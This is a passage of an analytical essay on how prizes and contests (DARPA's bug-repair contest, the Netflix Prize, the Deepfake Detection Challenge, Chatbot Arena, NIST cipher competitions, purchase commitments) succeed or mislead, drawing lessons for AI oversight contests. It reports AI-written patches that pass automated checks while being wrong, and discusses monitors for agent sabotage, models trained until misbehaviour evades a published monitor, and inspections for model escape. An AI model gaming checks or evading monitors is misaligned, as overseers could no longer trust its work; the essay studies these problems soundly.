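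Another problem was that a wrong patch could pass the automated checks, which confirm that the program still builds, passes its tests and no longer crashes. One common error was to stop an endless loop after a fixed number of steps without fixing its cause. Another patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. Experts who read the simple agents' patches rejected 38 percent of one agent's and 46 percent of the other's, although all had passed the automated checks. Among the more accurate contest systems, 16 to 21 percent of patches were wrong. Diecks (2026) reports in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that a larger review by Team Atlanta's researchers found 20 to 40 percent of 630 AI patches to be wrong in this way.

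This form of unintended gaming happened even though software repair is much easier to check than most AI oversight. Someone scoring a repair to a model's behaviour would have fewer tests to rely on and need expert review at least as much.

### Publishing the systems was not enough

Any team that accepted prize money had to release its system as open-source software, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). All seven teams did so. Seven months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues still found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams" (*OSS-CRS*, 2026).

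The main reason systems were unusable after the final was that teams had built them for cloud services that DARPA then shut down. The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own version of the same supporting software, which made it hard to combine the best bug-finder from one system with the best patcher from another. Chin and colleagues have a stake in calling the systems unusable because they built the replacement framework, and their own table lists standalone versions or local instructions for four of the seven. By August 2026, in their summary for USENIX (2026), they claimed only that the "majority" were unusable.

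The framework, called OSS-CRS, lets people combine parts of the contest systems and run them on their own machines. It works with any of the more than 1,000 projects that already use Google's fuzzing service, and the Open Source Security Foundation now hosts it. DARPA could have made some of this work unnecessary by requiring that, before the final, entrants' systems run on an ordinary computer and use a common interface for connecting parts. Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate track with tight limits on computing, which would suit the small teams that maintain most open-source software.

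DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real-world software, a small example of a reward that depends on adoption. Each team could earn up to $200,000, with no more than $10,000 for any one project. When the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. DARPA paid out $830,000, leaving about 40 percent of the money unspent.

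The teams had to change their systems to do this. In the contest, a system sent data to a scoring program, but maintainers needed reports they could read. Real flaws also differed from planted ones. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine medical devices, because the software in these devices usually comes as machine code rather than the source code that the contest used.

### What maintainers have adopted

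Maintainers have accepted many of the fixes. The fourth-placed team, FuzzingBrain, says it has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of these and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 more flaws in 16 projects. Maintainers had fixed nine of those and confirmed eight when Woeste wrote.

There is much less evidence that they have adopted the systems. In most published cases, the team that built a system runs it and sends the results to the maintainers. Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that it had signed agreements with "fewer than five" operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others could not get permission to use them.

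A few maintainers also thought it too aggressive for a team to introduce itself by submitting an AI-written patch. OpenSSF members suggested reporting the problem first and attaching the patch for consideration. Many projects were already overloaded. Chin and colleagues note that curl's maintainers had closed their bug-bounty scheme because AI-written reports overwhelmed the reviewers. The contest rewarded useful patches, but its scoring didn't involve maintainers judging whether they would accept them.

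As with driverless cars, the contest influenced industry most clearly through participants who went to work there. Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, joined Microsoft with several teammates. Microsoft says their ideas from the contest informed its bug-finding system, codenamed MDASH, and *Defense at AI speed* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that the company's security engineers use it. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of MDASH's raw findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The checking may be as valuable to maintainers as the discovery of the bugs.

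### How much was due to the contest

By late 2026, AI was finding serious flaws without any contest. In June, OpenAI launched Patch the Planet to help open-source projects deal with bugs (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*). Anthropic sends AI-written bug reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Athena, an industry coalition, had processed more than 20,000 findings and written over 2,000 patches by June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026).

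The effect of the bug-repair contest is hard to isolate because AI companies were improving their models' programming skills for commercial reasons, and every finalist depended on those models. The contest may also have influenced the models, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical help and could see what the teams needed. Former contestants say their tools do similar work to the large companies' products for much less money. That may be true, but the contestants compete with those companies.

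The best evidence for a separate contribution is the 16 patches that the finalists produced and the simple agents could not. But Zhang and colleagues tested those agents with models from 2025, and newer models may have closed the gap. Somebody could settle much of the question by running Atlantis and a current general-purpose agent on the same unfamiliar projects, with the same budget, and asking maintainers which patches they would accept. OSS-CRS already lets users set a spending limit for each system, so the comparison would be fairly cheap.

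## Winning scores that did not carry over: the Netflix Prize and the Deepfake Detection Challenge

Most machine-learning contests are simpler to run than DARPA's. The organisers publish some examples with the answers, keep the answers to others secret, and rank entrants by how well they predict the secret ones. Netflix and Facebook each offered $1 million in a contest of this kind, and both winning entries were less useful than their scores suggested. Netflix's winner predicted film ratings better, but Netflix never used the winning system. Facebook's winner could spot fake videos that the organisers had made, but did much worse on videos from the internet.

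### How teams won the Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix mostly rented DVDs by post. It chose films to recommend by predicting how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give each film. The company offered $1 million for predictions 10 percent more accurate than those of its own system, Cinematch, and gave entrants about 100 million ratings from 480,000 customers.

Netflix scored entries by root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. Squaring makes large errors count for more, so one prediction that is two stars off adds as much as four that are one star off. To win the prize, an entry had to reduce the error from Cinematch's 0.9525 stars to 0.8572, an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

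The public leaderboard showed each team's error on one set of ratings, but Netflix awarded the prize based on a second set, for which only Netflix could see the scores. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, a contestant's account, reports that teams beat Cinematch by more than 8.5 percent within 18 months. Teams did not reach the improvement required to win until 2009.

Much of the later progress came from blending models. Averaging two models' predictions helps when the models make different mistakes, because one's overestimate can cancel the other's underestimate. Even a weak model can improve a blend if its mistakes differ from those of the other models, so rival teams had reason to merge. The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, reached a 10.06 percent improvement by blending hundreds of models. Another merged team matched its score but lost because it submitted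 20 minutes later.

### What Netflix used and what it left out

Netflix got the useful part early, in 2007, when a team called Korbell won a smaller progress prize and gave the company its code. The winning entry was a blend of 107 models that had taken more than 2,000 hours of work. Amatriain and Basilico (2012), two Netflix engineers, explain in *Netflix Recommendations* that the company picked out the two best models. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and film with a short list of numbers and predicts a high rating where the lists match. The other was a kind of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine.

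| System | Error (stars) | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine alone | 0.899 | 5.6% |
| Matrix factorisation alone | 0.891 | 6.4% |
| Those two blended | 0.880 | 7.6% |
| 107 models (2007) | 0.872 | 8.4% |
| Hundreds of models (2009) | 0.857 | 10.1% |

The two models together provided about nine-tenths of the 2007 gain. Netflix still had to rework them to handle more than 5 billion ratings and the new ones customers kept adding. It then put both into service. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) say in *The Netflix Recommender System* that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings at Netflix.

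Netflix did not use the final blend because, Amatriain and Basilico write, the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". They give no figures for that effort, but going from two models to hundreds cut the error by only 0.023 stars.

By 2009, predicting ratings mattered less to Netflix's business, so even a blend that was easy to deploy would have been less useful. When Netflix only mailed DVDs, a star rating was its main sign that a customer had watched one. After it began streaming in 2007, it could see what people watched, when, and whether they gave up halfway. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt say the company learned from these data much better ways to choose recommendations than by high predicted ratings. In 2017 Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

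Contest rules could have reduced the cost, for example by limiting how much computing a system could use per prediction, but they could not have kept star ratings important. A shorter contest would have given Netflix's business less time to change.

### Facebook's test on unfamiliar videos

Facebook started the Deepfake Detection Challenge in December 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities. The deepfakes were videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Facebook filmed 3,426 paid actors to make them, so that everyone in its footage had agreed to appear.

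Entrants could train their detectors on 119,154 ten-second clips, 84 percent of them fake. The public leaderboard used another 4,000 clips, with different actors and one new method of swapping faces. The final test had 10,000 clips, half from the same filming project, with additional new actors, and half from the internet. Half the clips in both the leaderboard set and the final test were fake.

Entrants submitted their code, and the organisers ran it on the final test. Each detector had 90 hours to process the 10,000 clips on a single graphics processor, so a huge blend of models like those in the Netflix Prize risked running out of time. Facebook's own researchers entered but were not eligible for a prize, and their last entry dropped out because of running-time problems.

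By the end of March 2020, 2,114 teams had submitted 35,109 models. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, scored 65.18 percent on the final test. Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) shows that the best score on the public test, 82.56 percent, belonged to a different model, although VentureBeat quotes Facebook's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, describing the winning models as 82 percent accurate. Seferbekov's model had ranked fourth on the public test, and the other four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

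It is also unclear what the percentages measure. The results announcement calls them accuracy, but Facebook AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) calls them average precision, which reflects how many of the videos a detector ranks as most likely to be fake actually are.

A better comparison is between each winner's scores on the two halves of the final test. Facebook ranked entries by log loss, a penalty that depends on the probability the detector assigned to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and a detector that assigns 50 percent to every video scores 0.693. A confident wrong answer receives a much larger penalty.

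| Winner | Videos from Facebook's project | Videos from the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NTechLab | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.216 | 0.662 |

All five did well on new videos like those they were trained on, so they had not simply memorised the training clips or the actors. On internet videos, four did little better than a detector that always answers "50 percent", and NTechLab did worse. The five had nearly equal total penalties, so any team with a lower penalty on one half of the test had to have a higher one on the other. The table is therefore not evidence that being better at Facebook's videos made a detector worse at internet videos.

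The detectors could still tell some fakes from real videos. Dolhansky and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On internet videos, the best models reached 0.734. Part of the trouble was that the detectors were far too sure of their answers.

### The disqualifications

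Seferbekov came first only because Facebook removed the winning entries of two teams that had finished higher, saying they had broken the rules on outside data. According to Synced's *Facebook and Kaggle Face Backlash After Disqualifying Apparent ‘Deepfake Detection Challenge’ Winner* (2020), entrants could use such data if they announced it on the contest forum and everyone could get it for free. The leading team, All Faces Are Real, had taken faces from YouTube videos whose licence allowed commercial use, and said it had met these conditions.

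Facebook then asked the team to provide permission from the people in the videos, under a separate rule about how winners must document their work. The team could not identify those people and ended up seventh.

Facebook had good reason to care about consent because it had paid thousands of actors for theirs. But Seferbekov had asked on the forum about using YouTube videos, and nobody answered for three months. Organisers could avoid such disputes by answering questions about data publicly before the deadline and checking the leading teams' sources before the final test.

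The winners had to publish their code, but there is little sign that Facebook deployed their models. Engadget reported that the company was unlikely to do so soon because it already had its own detector. Schroepfer told reporters that the findings would help improve that detector.

### Why a larger test would not have helped

The detectors' trouble with internet videos is an example of distribution shift. Collecting more test videos like the ones used in training doesn't reveal this problem. Suppose a detector is right about 82 percent of videos like Facebook's and 65 percent of videos on the internet. A test with 4,000 of Facebook's videos will give a score of 82 percent, plus or minus 1.2 points. With 400,000 videos, the margin shrinks to 0.12 points, but the test still doesn't measure the detector's accuracy on internet videos.

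Facebook's solution was to take half the final test from another source. Without that half, the winners would have looked excellent.

The final test was still unrealistic in that half its videos were fake. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that on a real platform the share may be below one in a million. If 10 million videos included ten fakes, a detector that caught 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of genuine videos would catch nine fakes and raise about 100,000 false alarms. A contest for tools that detect rare misbehaviour by AI systems would have the same difficulty, so its scoring should reflect how many false alarms a tool would raise when misbehaviour is realistically rare.

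### How luck and feedback inflate a score

A leaderboard can also mislead when the test cases are perfectly representative. Suppose 200 entrants guess the answers to 1,000 two-way questions. Each will get 500 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16 questions. The best of the 200 scores will typically be 2.75 standard deviations above the average, or 54.3 percent. The leader's apparent advantage of more than four points over chance is a selection effect, and on new questions the leader would fall back to 50 percent.

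Using more questions reduces the effect of luck. With 10,000, the best guesser would score only about 51.4 percent. Luck therefore explains little of the 17-point gap between the deepfake detectors' two headline figures. If all 35,109 models had been equally good, the luckiest would have gained about three points on the 4,000 public videos.

Entrants who see their scores and try again can do more damage. Suppose one person submits 200 sheets of random answers to the same 1,000 questions, keeps the hundred or so that score above 50 percent, and then submits the majority answer to each question. The kept sheets average about 51.3 percent, but a majority vote of 100 of them scores about 60 percent. The entrant has learned only some of the answers to this particular test. Honest teams can do a milder version by accident when they keep whichever changes raise their score.

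Organisers usually limit how often a team can submit, or round scores to hide small differences. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a more systematic method. A team's score on the leaderboard changes only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. With a margin of three points, about 97 percent of the random sheets would leave a starting score of 50 percent unchanged, so the guesser could not tell which to keep. Blum and Hardt proved that the published scores stay accurate even when entrants adapt to them, and the method also worked on submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, which later hosted Facebook's contest.

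A team can get around the Ladder by opening many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test cases needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The number of test cases also grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes eight times as many.

In practice, repeated submission seems to do less harm than the theory allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. This may be partly because contestants mostly try to build good models and many of the test sets are large. But Kaggle normally creates its public and final tests by splitting one pool of data at random, so the study has little bearing on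 whether a model will work on data from somewhere else.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Selection is harder to detect when entrants can hide their failures. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and companies advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company could test many versions and publish only the best.

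Singh and colleagues simulated how much this might help. Their paper reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one place and about 100 points from ten in another. They also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena, the organisation that runs the site, replied that the two scores were within each other's margin of error and that any company could test privately. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objected that the simulation confused luck with real differences between versions, and that a benchmark is meant to pick the better version. Arena estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said it would fade as new votes came in. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once,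 it promised to label a model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

Arena is right that new votes remove the luck, but before then luck can raise a score by more than 11 points. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, and with margins that wide, the best of 27 copies would typically score about 20 points too high. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Arena's first reply also avoided the main complaint, that companies could hide the scores of versions they rejected.

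New votes do not help if a company picks the version that voters like best. Willison (2025) quotes Arena as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its ranked Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Such a model may keep its high score indefinitely without being better at anything else. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and an oversight contest could easily adopt both rules.

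### Deepfake detection in 2026

The scores from 2020 are out of date because the fakes have changed. Facebook's contest was about swapped faces, while current software can generate a whole scene from a written description. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine recent detectors on videos of people speaking, using 271 real clips and 2,420 from seven modern generators. The detectors' ROC-AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on an earlier collection of mostly swapped and animated faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on the new videos. One detector scored 0.14 on videos from Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated real videos as more likely to be fake than the generated ones. The best detector overall came from a team that included two of the benchmark's creators.

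People also did poorly. Student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, correctly identified 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the real videos, though they saw only five seconds of each video, without sound.

All nine detectors had been trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on videos from a single new generator, then tested it on other kinds of scene. Its ROC-AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine, and from 0.76 to 0.82 on average across all the generators. Retraining on a different generator left the average almost unchanged, and retraining on a third lowered it. Newer training data can therefore restore much of the lost performance, but it is hard to know in advance which data will.

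Commercial detectors have trouble with real-world fakes too. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on fakes shared on social media in 2024, in which no commercial system reached 90 percent accuracy. According to *VendorBench-100* (2026), the results were well below what vendors advertise.

High scores on current benchmarks may not reflect much skill at detecting fakes, either. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple classifier to the internal activity of a general-purpose video model not trained to find deepfakes. The classifier scored 0.885 on a large benchmark of AI-generated video, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and beat eight of the top ten. A contest organiser could run a baseline like this before offering any money.

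Recent contests have tightened their rules. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which teams had 24 hours and a single submission for the public test. The organisers then ran the leading systems on a private test with another type of fake and two new kinds of image damage. The public leader's score fell from 0.923 to 0.869 and it finished third, while the eventual winner, nearly tied with it on the public test, fell only from 0.922 to 0.917. Both tests used only still images with altered faces, so the winner's score is weak evidence of how well it would detect fully generated video.

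## Rewards tied to adoption: encryption standards, refrigerators and laboratory inspections

Netflix and Facebook paid for high scores, whether or not anyone used the winning systems. A sponsor can instead tie part of the reward to use, as DARPA did on a small scale when it paid finalists in its bug-repair contest to fix real software. In *Evidence Review*, written for the UK's aid department, Everett, Barnett and Verma (2011) examined 16 prizes and found that most prizes reward ideas and inventions, while few reward widespread use.

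### Contests to become the encryption standard

NIST, the US standards agency, runs open competitions to choose methods for encryption and for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The winners get no prize money, but their method becomes a federal standard that government agencies have to use and most software companies then adopt.

In 1997 NIST asked for a cipher to replace one whose keys were by then short enough to guess. It accepted 15 candidates, published them in full and invited anyone to attack them. Designers had to let anyone use their cipher for free if it won. NIST compared how fast the candidates ran on different hardware and cut the field to five in 1999. A year later it chose a cipher by two Belgian cryptographers. That cipher, now called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), is the most widely used of its type.

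NIST started a similar contest in 2016 for methods that could withstand quantum computers, which may one day break most of the signature schemes now in use. It accepted 69 candidates, picked the first four winners in 2022 and published the first standards in 2024.

Rival designers have good reason to look for faults in each other's work. In 2019 a group that included Jintai Ding, a co-designer of the Rainbow signature scheme, published an attack on a competing scheme, LUOV. Three years later Ward Beullens, a co-designer of LUOV, broke Rainbow.

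Attackers have broken several candidates late in the process:

| Method | First published | Stage reached | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2005 | Finalist | About 53 hours on a laptop, at the lowest security level |
| SIKE | 2011 | Fourth round | About an hour on one processor core, at the lowest security level |
| HAWK | 2022 | Third round of a later contest for signatures | 67 million times less work than before, for a small version |

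Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in July 2022, the same month that NIST had moved it to a further round, using a theorem from 1997. Microsoft had offered $50,000 to anyone who could break a small version of SIKE, and Castryck and Decru's program did so in about six minutes. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with an established method, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the traffic.

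### How an AI model broke HAWK

HAWK's designers include researchers at Leiden and at the Dutch institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that attackers could use a certain kind of symmetry in the grid against the scheme if they could find it efficiently. Nobody had established whether HAWK's grid had such a symmetry that an attacker could find.

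Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK that human experts had missed in two years of review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The first copy to consider the crucial idea rejected it as infeasible, but a second worked out how to use it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

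The attack cut the number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for the small version of HAWK. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers had intended, which would remove much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June 2026 and published the attack on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

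NIST's process worked in all three cases, because no broken candidate had become a standard. But SIKE and Rainbow had been public for 11 and 17 years when they were broken, so a long time without a successful attack does not prove that a method is safe.

### What survival shows

A method's survival is evidence of its strength only if the attackers would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Suppose two contests each have 100 candidates, 30 of them with a fatal flaw. If attackers in the first find 80 percent of these flaws, they eliminate 24 candidates, and six of the 76 survivors are flawed, or 8 percent. If attackers in the second find only 20 percent, they eliminate six, and 24 of the 94 survivors are flawed, or 26 percent. The survivors of both contests have the same clean record, but those from the second are about three times as likely to be flawed.

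Nobody knows the reviewers' true success rate, but partial attacks give some idea of how close they have come to breaking AES. AES scrambles a message in ten rounds, and researchers routinely attack weaker versions with fewer rounds. Mythos improved the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attacker would still need the encrypted versions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their own choosing, far more than anyone could collect. After 25 years of scrutiny, AES still has a large margin of safety against published attacks.

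The same model made much more progress on a less studied cipher. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports that Mythos reduced this to under 2³⁰ messages and that its attack recovers a key in less than an hour on a desktop computer. The two ciphers are too different for an exact comparison, but the contrast is what one would expect if years of attacks on AES had already found most of the easy improvements.

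Attackers also have to believe that success is possible. When Anthropic first asked Mythos to improve on the attacks against AES, the model gave up because it judged that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after a researcher told it that models tend not to put effort into problems they judge impossible. Human experts may also give up too early on attacking a method that has a strong reputation.

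Even a thorough public review leaves some risks untested. An intelligence agency that finds an attack may keep it secret. Programmers can also make mistakes when they turn a sound method into software, and Mythos had earlier found such mistakes in several major cryptographic libraries. Past reviews also cannot show how well a method will withstand better attackers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, but that became much less reassuring once a model could find a new attack in 60 hours.

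### Could oversight tools go through the same process?

NIST's use of public attacks would suit AI oversight well, because a successful attack is often easy to check even when the safety of the method is not. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running the demonstration code. If a company published a monitor meant to catch sabotage by AI agents, an attacker could submit a harmful action that the monitor had passed as safe. Organisers would have to confirm that the action was harmful, but would not need to prove anything about the monitor's behaviour in general.

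Some attacks are much harder to check. Mythos took about a week to find its AES attack, which needs too many messages for anyone to run in full. Two researchers at Anthropic then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An oversight contest open to AI-assisted entrants could attract more claims than its judges can read, so it would be better to accept only attacks that come with a working demonstration.

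Publishing a monitor's design is a greater difficulty. A good cipher remains secure when the attacker knows everything except the key, but developers could train a model against a published monitor, deliberately or otherwise, until the model's misbehaviour no longer looks suspicious. Organisers could publish the general method and keep some details secret, but then outsiders would be testing something slightly different from what companies use.

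NIST's contests are also slow. Its post-quantum contest took eight years to produce its first standards, while an oversight method may have to work on a new model within months. NIST can offer adoption as a prize because federal agencies have to follow its standards. No organisation can yet make AI companies use the winner of an oversight contest, so a sponsor would need some of them to commit to using it before the contest began.

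### Paying for each refrigerator sold

A sponsor that cannot require adoption can pay for it instead. In the early 1990s a group of US electricity companies offered $30 million for a better refrigerator through the Super Efficient Refrigerator Program. The refrigerator had to use at least 25 percent less electricity, contain no CFCs (coolants that damage the ozone layer), and cost customers no more than similar models. The companies would choose one manufacturer and pay it for each unit sold.

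Fourteen manufacturers submitted bids. The companies gave weight to a bidder's ability to make and distribute refrigerators in large numbers, and they tested prototypes from two finalists, Frigidaire and Whirlpool. Whirlpool won with three models that cut electricity use by 29.7 to 41 percent, and it committed to distributing 250,000 units. By the end of April 1997, customers nationwide had bought fewer than 100,000.

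If the $30 million was spread evenly over 250,000 refrigerators, the payment was $120 each. At that rate, the companies would have owed less than $12 million for the units sold. A lump-sum prize would have cost them the full $30 million whether or not anyone bought the winning model. Paying per unit left much of the risk with Whirlpool, which had to develop the refrigerators before it could earn anything from them.

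The refrigerators that did sell seem to have been worth the money. A preliminary 1996 assessment by Lee and Conger, summarised by Everett and colleagues, estimated benefits of $2.73 for every dollar of cost, or $1.87 if future savings were discounted more heavily. These figures include only electricity savings, not any benefit to the climate.

Lee and Conger's estimate rises to 6.7 when it includes better refrigerators outside the program, but this figure is much less certain. Frigidaire said competing had halved its usual 18-month development time. Other brands' refrigerators also became more efficient. Later federal standards required roughly the same improvement that the program had achieved. Someone who helped write the standards said the program had influenced them, but a Whirlpool representative called the similarity a "coincidence". Manufacturers also had to stop using CFCs, which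 gave them another reason to redesign their refrigerators at about the same time.

### Helping people to buy the product

A later refrigerator project in China focused more on buyers. It ran from 1999 to 2005 with $9.6 million from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, and $31.3 million from other sources. Eighteen manufacturers competed to design an efficient refrigerator, and 16 of them received small awards to cover the extra cost of taking part. The top two finished so close together that, after some unpleasantness, the organisers split the main prize between them.

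The project also trained engineers and shop staff, introduced efficiency labels and standards, and rewarded shops for selling efficient models. Annual production of these refrigerators rose from about 1 million to 10.6 million, and an independent evaluation found that the project had achieved twice its goal in about half the time. The project's chief technical adviser credited the combination of measures, saying that projects with a single measure had achieved little. There was no comparison group, so some of the increase might have happened without the project.

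Even a carefully designed prize can fail to create buyers. In 2005 the US National Academy of Engineering offered $1 million for a way to remove arsenic from well water in poor countries. The judges considered how well each device cleaned the water, its lifetime cost and whether local workers could make it. But they wanted something ready for wide use within four years, too little time for a new invention. The winner, Abul Hussam, had developed his filter in 1999 and had already distributed 25,000 of them.

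By 2011 about 250,000 of the filters were in use, 1 or 2 percent of the number needed. The warehouses were full, but a filter cost $42 and the people who needed one could rarely afford it. Hussam spent $650,000 of the prize on manufacturing and distribution, though the rules did not require it. He thought a promise to buy filters might have worked better than a prize.

### The vaccine purchase commitment

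In an advance purchase commitment, a sponsor agrees to buy a product that is not yet available, at a stated price, if it meets a standard. In 2009, five governments and the Gates Foundation launched a $1.5 billion commitment for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis in children.

Manufacturers had to sell the vaccine to poor countries for no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the commitment added $3.50 to the price of each early dose, up to a limit that depended on how much the company promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year for ten years, or 15 percent of the annual target of 200 million, could receive 15 percent of the $1.5 billion, or $225 million. That would cover the extra $3.50 on about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of the 300 million it had promised.

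These terms rewarded companies for building factories as well as for having a suitable vaccine. Countries had to request the vaccine and pay a small part of the cost, so a company could not collect the money for doses that nobody wanted. Unlike the refrigerator program, the commitment was open to any manufacturer whose vaccine qualified.

Three economists, one of whom had helped to invent the idea, defended it in *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020). They reported that more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. They also found that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world about five years sooner for this vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

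Critics objected that the commitment did not cause anyone to invent the first two vaccines. Pfizer and GSK were already far along in developing them for rich countries when donors announced the plan in 2007. The policy researcher Donald Light argued that much of the money would become extra profit for the two companies, and Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for a lower price.

The critics are probably right about invention, at least for the first two vaccines. It is more plausible that the commitment increased supply, because companies would otherwise have had little reason to build factories for customers who could pay so little. But a single comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had its own supply problems, cannot show how large the effect was. The best sign that the commitment improved the market may be that a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, later sold a vaccine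 for $2 a dose, although grants also helped pay for that vaccine's development.

Tying payment to use would be harder for AI oversight tools. A family that buys a refrigerator with its own money presumably wants to use it, but an AI company could install a free monitoring tool, let the toolmaker collect the sponsor's payment, and then ignore the alerts. A sponsor should therefore look for use that requires effort from the company, such as having engineers investigate the alerts. The sponsor could also pay in stages, with the largest payment after a year of continued use.

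### A prize for inspecting AI laboratories

One current prize tries to pay directly for oversight of AI companies. In October 2026 the nonprofit SFC offered between $5 million and $20 million for inspections in which one leading AI laboratory helps check another's safety. Yang's Chinese news report, *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (2026), calls these "independently supervised and peer-assisted" (ISPA) inspections. They cover dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as the model escaping its test environment or somebody stealing it.

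Each inspection involves three organisations: a supervisor, a contractor and the laboratory being inspected. The supervisor is a non-government body with expertise in auditing AI. It starts the inspection, takes main responsibility for it and acts on behalf of the public. The contractor is another laboratory, which the supervisor hires to provide specialist staff, computing power and AI models. The inspected laboratory agrees to take part to improve its safety and give others reason to trust it. If two laboratories inspect each other, each of the two inspections needs its own supervisor, contractor and inspected laboratory roles.

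The investor Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million, plus up to $5 million more in a one-to-two match with other funders. If that means he gives one dollar for every two from them, the others would contribute up to $10 million, bringing the total to the advertised maximum of $20 million.

The money is for non-government bodies, but Yang does not say what they must do to win it, how SFC will divide it or when the offer ends. The report names no laboratory that has agreed to take part. As described, the terms specify who should carry out an inspection but set no standard for its quality.

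That matters because a thorough inspection costs more than a superficial one. Suppose they cost $2 million and $500,000, and a supervisor receives $3 million for either. The supervisor keeps $1 million after a thorough inspection and $2.5 million after a superficial one. A conscientious supervisor might still inspect thoroughly, but the prize would give it no financial reason to.

### Would the prize add anything?

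AI companies will soon have outside inspections even without the prize. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits. From January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries (MINT Research, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). A prize that only increased the number of inspections would therefore add less than it would have a year earlier.

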